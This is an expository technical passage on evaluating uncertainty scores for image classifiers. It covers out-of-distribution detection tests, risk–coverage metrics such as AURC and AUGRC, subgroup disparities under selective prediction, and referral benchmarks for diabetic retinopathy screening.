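Li and colleagues think there is a more fundamental problem than the choice of data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of those features, the classifier can call it a dog with full confidence. Scores that use the predicted probabilities show whether the model is unsure which familiar label to give, and scores that use internal representations show whether the input produces unusual features. Neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

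One test of the second kind of score used a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), on which it reached 95% accuracy. The network was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its representations of the two overlapped almost completely. A standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

They also measured how well the representations could separate familiar images from foreign ones. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the representations of both, which a real detector could never do. The classifier still made errors on the harder foreign sets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The distance scores also missed some of the information that was present.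 Keeping only the most useful directions in the representation raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the useful directions differed between foreign sets, and picking the best ones for one set made detection worse on others.

Probability-based scores can make familiar images look unfamiliar, and the reverse. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is rightly unsure. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000 used in training, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

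The largest-probability score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 ImageNet networks and three foreign datasets. On average, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted about two thirds of the foreign ones. The other three probability-based scores tested were nearly as bad.

### Bigger models, more data and epistemic scores

Performance improved only slowly as networks grew larger and their training data more varied. Even with the best of the four scores, the largest network in the comparison, trained on internet-scale data, failed to flag 45% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The linear classifier did not exceed an AUROC of 0.95 on that network's representations, even though it had been trained on the foreign images.

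The critique matters most for scores meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that unlimited familiar data would make a Bayesian model certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, like the regret in the previous section, even though the model could still encounter foreign inputs. They illustrate this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks in which only the last layer is Bayesian. As the training set grew, the classifier got worse at detecting foreign inputs, and its performance approached that of a model with no epistemic estimate.

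This argument seems right for a model whose parameters the familiar data can determine, such as a single layer on top of fixed features. It is weaker for a whole network, because photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks, however many there are, don't determine how the network should respond to a teapot. Several networks could agree on every familiar photograph and still disagree about the teapot.

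The gain from that disagreement is modest. On ImageNet's far sets, Hofman and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.820 for a deep ensemble's epistemic score and 0.779 for a single network. On the near sets, the figures were 0.783 and 0.777, and the best method in their benchmark reached only 0.806. Epistemic scores therefore help mainly with images that are clearly unlike the training data.

Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helps only when that class's training examples resemble the foreign inputs at test time. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

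One could also skip the classifier, model the familiar data directly and flag any input that has a low density under the model. This score leaves out the foreign data's density, so it isn't the density ratio, which is the perfect score for this test. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same density, although foreign values are hardly ever near −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Ranking inputs from low to high gives 0.92, the best possible. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left would produce the same ranking, so it would detect foreign inputs better than the perfect model does.

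### Faults in the foreign sets

Some of the sets assumed so far to be foreign contain familiar objects. If a fifth of the "foreign" photographs show a familiar class and are otherwise ordinary, a perfect detector will score them like the familiar ones, and its AUROC will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A detector that reacts to an irrelevant difference between the two collections, such as how the images were resized, could have a higher AUROC.

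Bitterwolf and colleagues responded to this problem in 2023 with NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". According to Hofman and colleagues, Bitterwolf's team inspected each of its 5,879 images to make sure that none showed any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team also published 2,715 cleaned images from eleven foreign sets already in use. Zhang and colleagues adopted NINCO as one of their near sets. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, because the content of these images overlapped with the familiar classes.

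A foreign set can also be too easy to recognise. OpenOOD excludes two formerly popular sets because their images contain obvious artefacts, which let a detector separate them without recognising what the images show.

Large pretrained models complicate this test further because they may have already trained on images like the ones meant to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Their accuracy on familiar images barely differed from that of similar networks. A developer looking only at the AUROC would think the score had detected novel objects, when the network had already seen objects of these kinds in training.

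Even among clean sets, the choice of set can reverse a conclusion. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, DDU beat a single ordinary network on ImageNet's far sets, 0.798 to 0.779, but did much worse on the near sets, 0.681 to 0.777. On CIFAR-10 it won on both. Someone who saw only the CIFAR-10 results, or only the far-set results, would choose DDU, even though their own foreign inputs might look like the ImageNet near sets.

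### What a high AUROC leaves untested

A high AUROC on a clean foreign set shows that the score can filter out inputs of that kind. A hospital worried about photographs of paperwork in its scan folder could run the test on such photographs. It would also need to consider how often they arrive, because AUROC doesn't depend on their frequency. Hofman and colleagues cut the larger set down to the size of the smaller, so their test has equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs. With bell-curve scores and an AUROC of 0.98, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs catches about 90% of foreign ones. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are foreign, the filter flags about 90 of them along with nearly 5,000 ordinary scans.

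As the clinic example in the first section showed, the test doesn't measure how well the scores identify wrong predictions on familiar inputs, because shuffling the scores among those inputs would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The same shuffling argument applies to the foreign inputs, so a high AUROC can't show which of them would be most useful to label. Labelling many of them would be useless, since no label in an airplane-or-truck task fits a photograph of a house number. Among familiar inputs, the test counts a high uncertainty score as an error even when the model has seen few similar examples and a label would help it a great deal.

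Researchers disagree about whether a good score should flag inputs that have changed but still have a right answer. Mukhoti and colleagues treat corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign, so a score does well if it flags a blurred photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues also run a version of OpenOOD, called full-spectrum detection, that counts corrupted ImageNet photographs as familiar and penalizes scores that flag them. All current methods do much worse on this version.

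A language example from Li and colleagues shows how much this decision matters. They took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested whether its uncertainty could detect SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. At least 95% of the SNLI pairs passed as familiar, the rate a random score would give. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so a model that had learned the task well could be both confident and correct on these pairs.

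Training a model to tell datasets apart can make it worse at recognising familiar classes in shifted images. In outlier exposure, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees images from an outside collection. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it became better at detecting most other datasets. But its accuracy on shifted images of the CIFAR-10 classes fell by more than 10%.

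## Selective prediction and risk–coverage curves

Selective prediction depends mainly on whether the model's predictions are right, which dataset-separation tests ignore. The model withholds its most uncertain predictions, and a good uncertainty score leaves few errors among the rest. The test requires only labelled data and a ranking of the inputs, so researchers can run it on familiar inputs, shifted inputs, or both.

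### Building the curve

To build a risk–coverage curve, a researcher sorts the test predictions from most to least confident and adds them one at a time until all are included, recording the error rate among the included predictions at each step. This error rate is the selective risk, and the curve plots it against coverage. Clinical studies often plot the same trade-off against the referral rate.

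Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and three are wrong. Score A puts the errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, counting from the most confident, and score B puts them at ranks 5, 6 and 7. The selective risks are:

| Predictions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
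| Score B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The curves cross at 50% coverage. For a user who keeps four predictions, B is the better choice because it has no errors, while A has one. For a user who keeps eight, A is better because it still has only one error, while B has three.

### AURC and its rescaled versions

Most papers reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Lower is better, so in the example B, with an AURC of 0.197, ranks better than A, with 0.324. Some work on language models now uses AURC too, such as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

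The accuracy–rejection curve plots the accuracy of the kept predictions against the share withheld, so it contains the same information as the risk–coverage curve. The area under it is 0.676 for A and 0.803 for B, which is one minus the AURC in each case.

An AURC is hard to interpret without knowing the classifier's error rate. A score that ranks predictions at random has the same expected risk at every coverage, so its expected AURC is the error rate, here 0.3. Score A does worse than random ranking. An AURC of 0.05 could come from a useless score on a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, or from an ideal score on a much worse classifier.

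The excess AURC (E-AURC) is meant to correct for this by subtracting the AURC of an ideal score, which ranks every error last. With three errors in ten, the ideal AURC is 0.065, so the E-AURC is 0.259 for A and 0.132 for B. But the E-AURC still depends on accuracy. On a large test set, a random score has an E-AURC of about 0.25 if the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and about 0.095 if it is wrong 10% of the time, although the score is equally useless in both cases.

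Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide the excess by the excess of a random score. The resulting normalised AURC (NAURC) is 0 for an ideal score and 1 for a random one. A's NAURC is 1.10 and B's is 0.56.

For a fixed set of predictions, each of these measures only shifts, stretches or flips the AURC, so they all rank the scores in the same order and none could rank A above B.

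### AUGRC and the weight of confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging the selective risk at all, because it is the risk only for patients whose predictions the model has already kept. They think an evaluation of the whole system should measure the risk for any patient who arrives, including those whose predictions the model will withhold. So they divide the number of kept errors by the number of all inputs and call the result the generalised risk. The area under its curve is the AUGRC.

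With score A, the accepted inputs include one error at each of the first eight coverage levels, two at the ninth and three at the tenth. The total is 13, and dividing by ten inputs and ten levels gives an AUGRC of 0.13. Score B's total is 15, which gives 0.15, so A is better by AUGRC.

The failure AUROC, the probability that a wrong prediction gets lower confidence than a right one, also ranks A above B. Of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, A orders 14 correctly (0.67) and B orders 12 (0.57).

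Traub and colleagues prove that AUGRC depends only on the accuracy and the failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

The last term is the AUGRC of an ideal score, and the rest is the penalty for errors that rank above correct predictions. AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong or only the more confident one is wrong. Raising either the accuracy or the failure AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

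For the example, the formula gives 0.115 and 0.135 rather than 0.13 and 0.15 because it describes a smooth curve. The average over the ten separate coverage levels is higher by the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions, which is negligible on a test set of 10,000.

AURC and AUGRC disagree here because of the error at rank 1. That error counts at every coverage level, and it raises the AURC most at the lowest levels, where few predictions are kept. It accounts for 0.293 of A's AURC of 0.324. An error at rank 1 adds 29 times as much to the AURC as an error at rank 10, but only 10 times as much to the AUGRC.

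The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is a weighted average of the losses. Each loss has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 at the median confidence, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit. The corresponding weight for AUGRC is G, which can't exceed 1.

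On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a method that learns a separate score for abstaining with MC dropout, using the entropy of its averaged prediction. The method with the learned score had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC, but MC dropout had the better AURC. Four of the learned score's 446 errors were among its most confident predictions, and these four were enough to reverse the ranking. The most confident errors of both methods were on photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling mistakes can determine which method has the lower AURC.

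Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which of 13 scores ranked in the top three on five of six datasets. The choice looks less important in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), which reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between rankings by AUGRC and by excess AURC. The paper keeps excess AURC as its main measure because it aims to emphasise errors among the most confident predictions. Traub and colleagues call the extra weight on these errors a flaw, but it is useful to someone who will act only on those predictions.

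When the coverage is known in advance, it seems better to compare risks at that coverage than areas under the curves. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that does best at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80%. The area under its curve looks good, but someone running the system at 80% should choose another policy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports the largest coverage that meets a given limit on risk, which is what a laboratory with such a limit would want.

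### Details that change the number

The same predictions can have different AURCs depending on how the area is calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the distance between the first and last coverage levels. Under this convention, score A would have an AURC of 0.288 instead of 0.324, and score B would have 0.202 instead of 0.197. The gap between conventions shrinks on larger test sets, but it makes published AURCs hard to compare when they differ only slightly. According to the same paper, pooling predictions from several training runs can also give an appreciably different AURC from averaging the runs, because confidence values from different runs may not be on the same scale.

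Ties are another problem because, if many predictions have the same score, the curve depends on their order in the file. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each group of ties.

Ties can also arise without anyone noticing. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which destroys the ranking among the most confident predictions. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 and cut the AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095, with the same network and predictions. A new method tested against the rounded baseline would have looked much better than it was.

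### Failure detection across kinds of shift

That finding came from a larger study in which Jaeger and colleagues tested whether any published score detects a classifier's errors better than the softmax probability. Separate research groups had worked on misclassification, out-of-distribution inputs, selective prediction and predictive uncertainty, each with its own tests, and had rarely compared their methods. Jaeger and colleagues ran methods from all four areas on six image datasets and used AURC throughout.

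They tested on held-out data and on several kinds of shift. In sub-class shift, the images show new kinds of objects that still belong to the trained classes, such as an ape species missing from the training photographs. Corruption shift damages the images, for example by blurring them, in 15 ways at five strengths. In new-class shift, the foreign images belong to no trained class, so every prediction on them counts as an error. Here the team excluded the classifier's mistakes on familiar images from the evaluation so that the result would reflect the new classes.

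These are the results for five of the twelve scores they computed with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, as AURC times 1,000:

| Score | Held-out data | Sub-class shift | Corruptions | New classes: CIFAR-10 | New classes: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, one pass | 70.2 | 230 | 289 | 312 | 321 |
| Largest probability, MC dropout | **67.0** | **217** | **269** | **311** | 318 |
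| Average entropy, MC dropout (aleatoric) | 72.5 | 218 | 274 | 313 | 308 |
| Mutual information, MC dropout (epistemic) | 76.9 | 221 | 282 | 313 | 302 |
| Largest raw score, one pass | 87.6 | 233 | 312 | 318 | **270** |

The overall result is close to the pattern in the table. A softmax baseline, either from one forward pass or averaged over MC dropout passes, was best or nearly best on every held-out set and on every shift except new classes. None of the methods proposed to replace it did better across the range of tests.

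Scores designed for out-of-distribution detection, such as the largest raw score before the softmax, performed best only when the out-of-distribution images were very different from the in-distribution ones. Jaeger and colleagues put Tiny ImageNet in that group, but it is near in OpenOOD's classification. The advantage of these scores mostly disappeared when the new classes were similar to the in-distribution classes, and the softmax baselines beat them widely on corruptions and sub-classes. A developer who chose a score because it separated distant datasets well could therefore end up with more undetected errors on blurred photographs.

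Jaeger and colleagues also tested average entropy and mutual information, the usual measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They expected mutual information to do best on new classes, where the model should lack knowledge, and average entropy to do best on held-out data. Average entropy generally beat mutual information on held-out data, but mutual information had no consistent advantage under shift, although it had a small one in the Tiny ImageNet column. They concluded that they could not tell the two types of uncertainty apart in their results.

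This is strong evidence against using mutual information from MC dropout to detect errors, but weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty in general, because the comparison did not include deep ensembles and because total uncertainty is the best possible score for this test.

### What later results change

Traub and colleagues reran the same benchmark with AUGRC and found that no score consistently beat the largest softmax probability, though MC dropout improved on it in most settings. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarises the literature in similar terms, adding a benchmark on medical images under shift in which no single score dominated. Its summary reviews earlier evaluations, so it isn't an independent test.

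Cattelan and Silva's results qualify the finding more seriously. They examined 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that some had what they call "broken" confidence estimates. One very accurate network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had an error rate of at least 5% at every coverage level, and at low coverage its error rate rose as it withheld more predictions.

The repair subtracts the average from the network's raw class scores, divides by a measure of the scores' overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence. The size measure has one adjustable setting, and tuning it on ImageNet took fewer than 500 labelled images. The repair lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalized area under the risk–coverage curve (NAURC) from 0.44 to 0.17, and the model could then reach a 2% error rate while keeping 55% of its predictions.

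Adjustments like this improved considerably on the largest softmax probability for 58 of the 84 classifiers, but nothing they tried did so for the other 26. The softmax baseline can therefore be beaten more often than the earlier comparison suggests, but the score that beats it comes from the same single pass through the network and contains no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Cattelan and Silva also found, contrary to a common assumption, that overconfident networks tended to rank their errors well. The networks whose ranking could be repaired were underconfident, often giving too much probability to the least likely classes. Modern training recipes that soften the labels are a suspected cause.

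Another possible revision is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) does this, testing on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so it computes the area under the risk–coverage curve using the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level. By construction, the result can never be worse than with either score alone. It is an upper limit on how well the two scores could do, because the thresholds are chosen with knowledge of which predictions were wrong. A deployed system would have to set them beforehand.

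### Accuracy and the shape of the curve

A more accurate model usually has a better risk–coverage curve, whatever confidence score it uses, because it has fewer errors to reject and the curve ends at its overall error rate at full coverage. In Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the vision transformer had 98.8% accuracy and an AURC of 0.00095, while the convolutional network had 94.4% accuracy and an AURC of 0.0056, about six times as high. Their failure AUROCs were 0.949 and 0.937, so the two networks ranked their own mistakes almost equally well, and nearly all of the difference in AURC came from accuracy.

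The effect held across the 84 classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested. After they repaired the confidence scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC was extremely close to 1, so the classifiers' AURC ranking could be predicted almost exactly from accuracy alone.

NAURC also followed accuracy under distribution shift. It became considerably worse on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set and on corrupted images, and the drop in accuracy explained the change.

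An ensemble's lower risk–coverage curve is hard to interpret. Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that ensembles may simply be better predictors, with no special ability to estimate uncertainty.

Failure AUROC does not take the overall error rate into account, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that it can still mislead when a method changes the classifier, because the method then also changes which predictions are wrong and is scored on a different set of errors. Suppose a model's 100 errors have a failure AUROC of 0.8. A new training method adds another 100 errors, all with lower confidence than any correct prediction, and leaves the rest of the ranking about the same. The model is now wrong twice as often, but its failure AUROC rises to about 0.9.

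ConfidNet trains an extra component to predict the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better failure AUROC than MC dropout, but MC dropout had the lower AURC because it made the classifier more accurate. MC dropout is therefore the better choice here for reducing undetected errors. Someone studying uncertainty estimates would want to know how well ConfidNet detects MC dropout's errors.

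Normalising the area is one way to address the accuracy problem. NAURC is 1 for a random score and 0 for an ideal score, whatever the classifier, so it can compare scores across models with different error rates. But Cattelan and Silva found that more accurate networks still tended to have better NAURCs after the repair, and took this to mean that better predictors are also better at predicting their own failures. Traub and colleagues add that NAURC, like AURC, puts heavy weight on confident errors. Subtracting the ideal AUGRC from the AUGRC avoids this weight and leaves the failure AUROC term in the formula above.

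The other reply is to compare scores at equal accuracy, most simply by computing them all from one model so that the errors are the same. The three MC dropout scores in the table rank the same averaged predictions, so the differences between them can't come from accuracy. On held-out CIFAR-100 data, the largest averaged probability had an AURC of 0.067 and mutual information had 0.077. The same check for an ensemble is to rank its predictions once by disagreement and once by total entropy. If disagreement does no better, the ensemble's lower curve is no evidence that its epistemic estimate is good.

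Comparing two separately trained methods is harder because, even if a researcher matches the models by accuracy, one may be wrong mostly on ambiguous images and the other mostly on unfamiliar ones.

### A model with no epistemic estimate can win

Even when models are equally accurate, a score can do very well at selective prediction without measuring epistemic uncertainty, because the right score for this task is total uncertainty.

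Suppose a classifier must withhold 200 of its predictions on 1,000 inputs. It makes 100 errors on 200 ambiguous inputs, where nobody could do better than chance, and 40 errors, all avoidable, on 160 unfamiliar inputs. It gets the other 640 right.

A score that only measures ambiguity would withhold the 200 ambiguous inputs, leaving 40 errors among 800 predictions, or 5%. A perfect epistemic score would withhold the 160 unfamiliar inputs and, because it ranks the rest equally, 40 others at random. On average, this leaves about 95 errors, or 12%. The perfect epistemic score therefore gives more than twice the error rate of a score that contains no epistemic information.

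Normalising the area doesn't help, since the number of errors is the same for both scores. If the test set had few ambiguous inputs, the epistemic score would do much better, so success on this test partly depends on how clean the labels are. The test suits a deployed system that needs to withhold errors whatever their cause, but it can't establish that a score called epistemic uncertainty measures missing knowledge.

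### Subgroups that the average hides

A model can have a good risk–coverage curve for the whole population and a bad one for some groups within it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated.

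Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the true label and the misleading clue. They trained the models in the ordinary way and withheld the least confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest accuracy often did not benefit:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces and gender is the misleading clue, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more.
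- On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the misleading clue, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some coverage levels and fell at others.

They also compared the models with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but picks them without regard to group. The models did substantially worse than this rule on the worst group, so withholding predictions was itself widening the gap.

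Withholding low-confidence predictions can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another. Define a prediction's margin as its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Suppose margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1 in the first and −0.5 in the second. With no withholding, the groups have accuracies of 84% and 31%. If the model keeps only predictions with a confidence above 1, the accuracies are 96% and 18%. Accuracy falls in the second group because its more confident predictions are more likely to be wrong.

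Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, withholding more predictions raises a group's accuracy if the model is right on at least half of the group to begin with, and lowers it otherwise. This explains the result on CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group started below 50%.

MC dropout confidence gave similar results to the softmax probability, even though an epistemic score might reasonably be expected to catch these errors, since a model that has learned a misleading clue could learn better from more examples that contradict it. If the group is small, the AURC for the whole test set would not reveal the failure, so checking for it requires a separate curve for each group, and therefore knowing which groups matter.

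Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. These models had similar accuracies across groups, and withholding predictions then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels for the training data, and hospitals may not have recorded the relevant ones.

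## Referring retinal scans to a doctor

Selective prediction only helps if someone can deal with the inputs for which the model withholds a prediction. In screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye specialist reviews them. Doctors can often prevent loss of sight if they find the disease early, but there are too few of them to study every patient's photographs closely. Several groups have used stored scans to simulate the screening arrangement from the first section, and one also ran a dataset-separation test on the same models.

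### The first referral experiments

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US collection used in a public machine learning competition. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). In one version of the task, the network had to recognise moderate disease or worse (grades 2 to 4), and in a harder version it had to recognise mild disease as well.

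Leibig and colleagues used the spread of the MC dropout predictions as the uncertainty score. They referred the most uncertain scans and scored the network on the rest, mainly by its diagnostic AUROC, which measures how well the network ranks diseased scans above healthy ones.

For moderate disease, this AUROC was 0.927 with no scans referred, and it rose to 0.938, 0.947 and 0.956 when 10%, 20% and 30% were referred. On Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 0.955 to 0.978 with 30% referred. A stronger network from the competition had an AUROC of 0.947 on EyePACS with no referrals and the same 0.956 with 30% referred. Switching to the stronger network therefore raised the AUROC about as much as referring 20% of the scans.

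The network's ordinary output, with dropout switched off, was much less useful for choosing which scans to refer. On the mild-disease task, it did worse than choosing at random until about 30% of the scans had been referred.

Leibig and colleagues found that, at one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred scans came from patients whose two eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of the kept scans. The most uncertain scans mostly had grades on either side of the line between healthy and diseased. A doctor would want to see these patients, but much of this uncertainty is probably ambiguity about where to draw the line, which is closer to aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty.

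On average, the networks were most uncertain about ordinary ImageNet photographs, as they should be, but they were less uncertain about the unfamiliar Messidor scans than about new EyePACS scans. A test of whether uncertainty separates the two scan collections would probably have scored below chance, even though referral worked well on Messidor.

### A public benchmark in 2019

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford turned the procedure into a public benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019). They kept the EyePACS training scans and the moderate-disease threshold, and added a test on APTOS, a collection from India with different cameras and a different patient population. For each method, they trained a network of about 2.5 million parameters nine times to measure the variation between runs.

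They ranked scans by total uncertainty. These are the accuracies on the scans the model kept:

| Method | EyePACS, all kept | EyePACS, 70% kept | EyePACS, 50% kept | APTOS, all kept | APTOS, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
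| MC dropout | 84.5% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | **85.3%** | **88.1%** | **92.4%** | **79.4%** | **87.1%** |

All the methods were about equally accurate with no referral, so accuracy explains little of the gap at 50% referral. The comparison between the plain network and MC dropout is especially easy to interpret because Filos and colleagues used the same trained weights for both and changed only whether dropout stayed on at prediction time. Keeping it on cut the error rate on the half of EyePACS that wasn't referred from 13.9% to 8.7%.

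Filos and colleagues also wanted to show that the field relied on the wrong tests. Researchers often compared Bayesian methods on the UCI regression datasets, which are small tables with 4 to 16 input features. In an earlier comparison by Bui and colleagues, which averaged UCI rankings from several papers, MC dropout came second to last, well behind mean-field variational inference. On retinal scans, MC dropout did better than mean-field variational inference. Filos and colleagues suggest that some methods "overfit" their uncertainty to the simple datasets.

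That reading needs some caution because the reversal depends on which UCI comparison one starts from. The paper also lists UCI results from other sources, in which MC dropout has a better log-likelihood than mean-field variational inference on seven of nine datasets. The retinal ranking also changed when some of the same researchers repeated the work with a larger network.

### Two kinds of shift in the RETINA Benchmark

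The later RETINA Benchmark uses ResNet-50, a standard image network with roughly ten times as many parameters. It covers six methods for training a single network, and an ensemble of three networks for each method. Band and colleagues searched at least 32 training configurations per method and trained the best one six times. They again ranked scans by total uncertainty.

The benchmark has two shifts. In the severity shift, the networks trained on 33,545 EyePACS scans with at most moderate disease, and the shifted test set had 3,524 scans with severe or advanced disease. In the country shift, they trained on EyePACS scans of all grades, and the shifted test set had 2,929 scans from APTOS.

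Under severity shift, referral raised accuracy for most methods. MC dropout recognised disease in 86.4% of the severe scans with no referral, in 99.5% of those it kept at 50% referral, and in all of those it kept at 70%. The plain network's accuracy at the same referral rates was 74.4%, 93.2% and 98.6%. Every severe scan is diseased, so accuracy here is the share of diseased scans the model detects, and a model that called every scan diseased would have scored 100%.

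Band and colleagues take MC dropout's result as a sign that including epistemic uncertainty can make a model more reliable, but the evidence for this is mixed. MC dropout was already 12 points more accurate before any referral. The deep ensemble, which also captures epistemic uncertainty, started level with the plain network and then fell behind it, at 89.8% with half the scans referred.

Country shift produced the benchmark's most worrying result. With no referral, the models had higher diagnostic AUROCs on the Indian scans than on the American ones. Nearly all of them also met the minimum standard of the British National Health Service, which is to flag at least 85% of diseased scans and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. On the American scans, only MC dropout and its ensemble did. But referring uncertain scans then made the diagnostic AUROC of most models worse:

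| Method | APTOS AUROC, no referral | 50% referred | 70% referred | APTOS accuracy, no referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | **0.942** | 0.912 | 0.674 | **87.5%** | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
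| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 0.932 | **0.949** | **0.942** | 87.0% | **93.7%** | **94.0%** |

On EyePACS, a set of American scans, the ensemble of MC dropout networks had the highest diagnostic AUROC of the twelve models when averaged over all referral rates, and a single mean-field network had the lowest. On APTOS, a set of Indian scans, the mean-field network ranked second and the MC dropout ensemble ninth, so a developer who chose the best model on the American scans would have picked one of the worse ones for India.

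### Why AUROC fell while accuracy rose

MC dropout's AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.653 on the Indian scans, while its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2%. Band and colleagues say the dip occurs because, at high referral rates, a model starts to refer scans on which it is confident and correct. That probably explains part of the dip, but not why accuracy didn't fall.

Accuracy counts each scan once, so the more common class dominates it, whereas AUROC compares diseased scans with healthy ones, so both classes have equal influence even if one has far fewer scans.

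For the kept scans, let s be the share of diseased scans that the model calls diseased and c the share of healthy scans that it calls healthy. Every correctly classified diseased scan has a higher predicted probability of disease than every correctly classified healthy scan, so the AUROC is at least s × c, which is never below s + c − 1. If half of the kept scans were diseased, the accuracy would be (s + c)/2, and an accuracy of 88.2% would imply an AUROC of at least 0.764. The actual AUROC was 0.653, so the classes must have been unbalanced. By the same arithmetic, the rarer class made up at most about a third of the kept scans.

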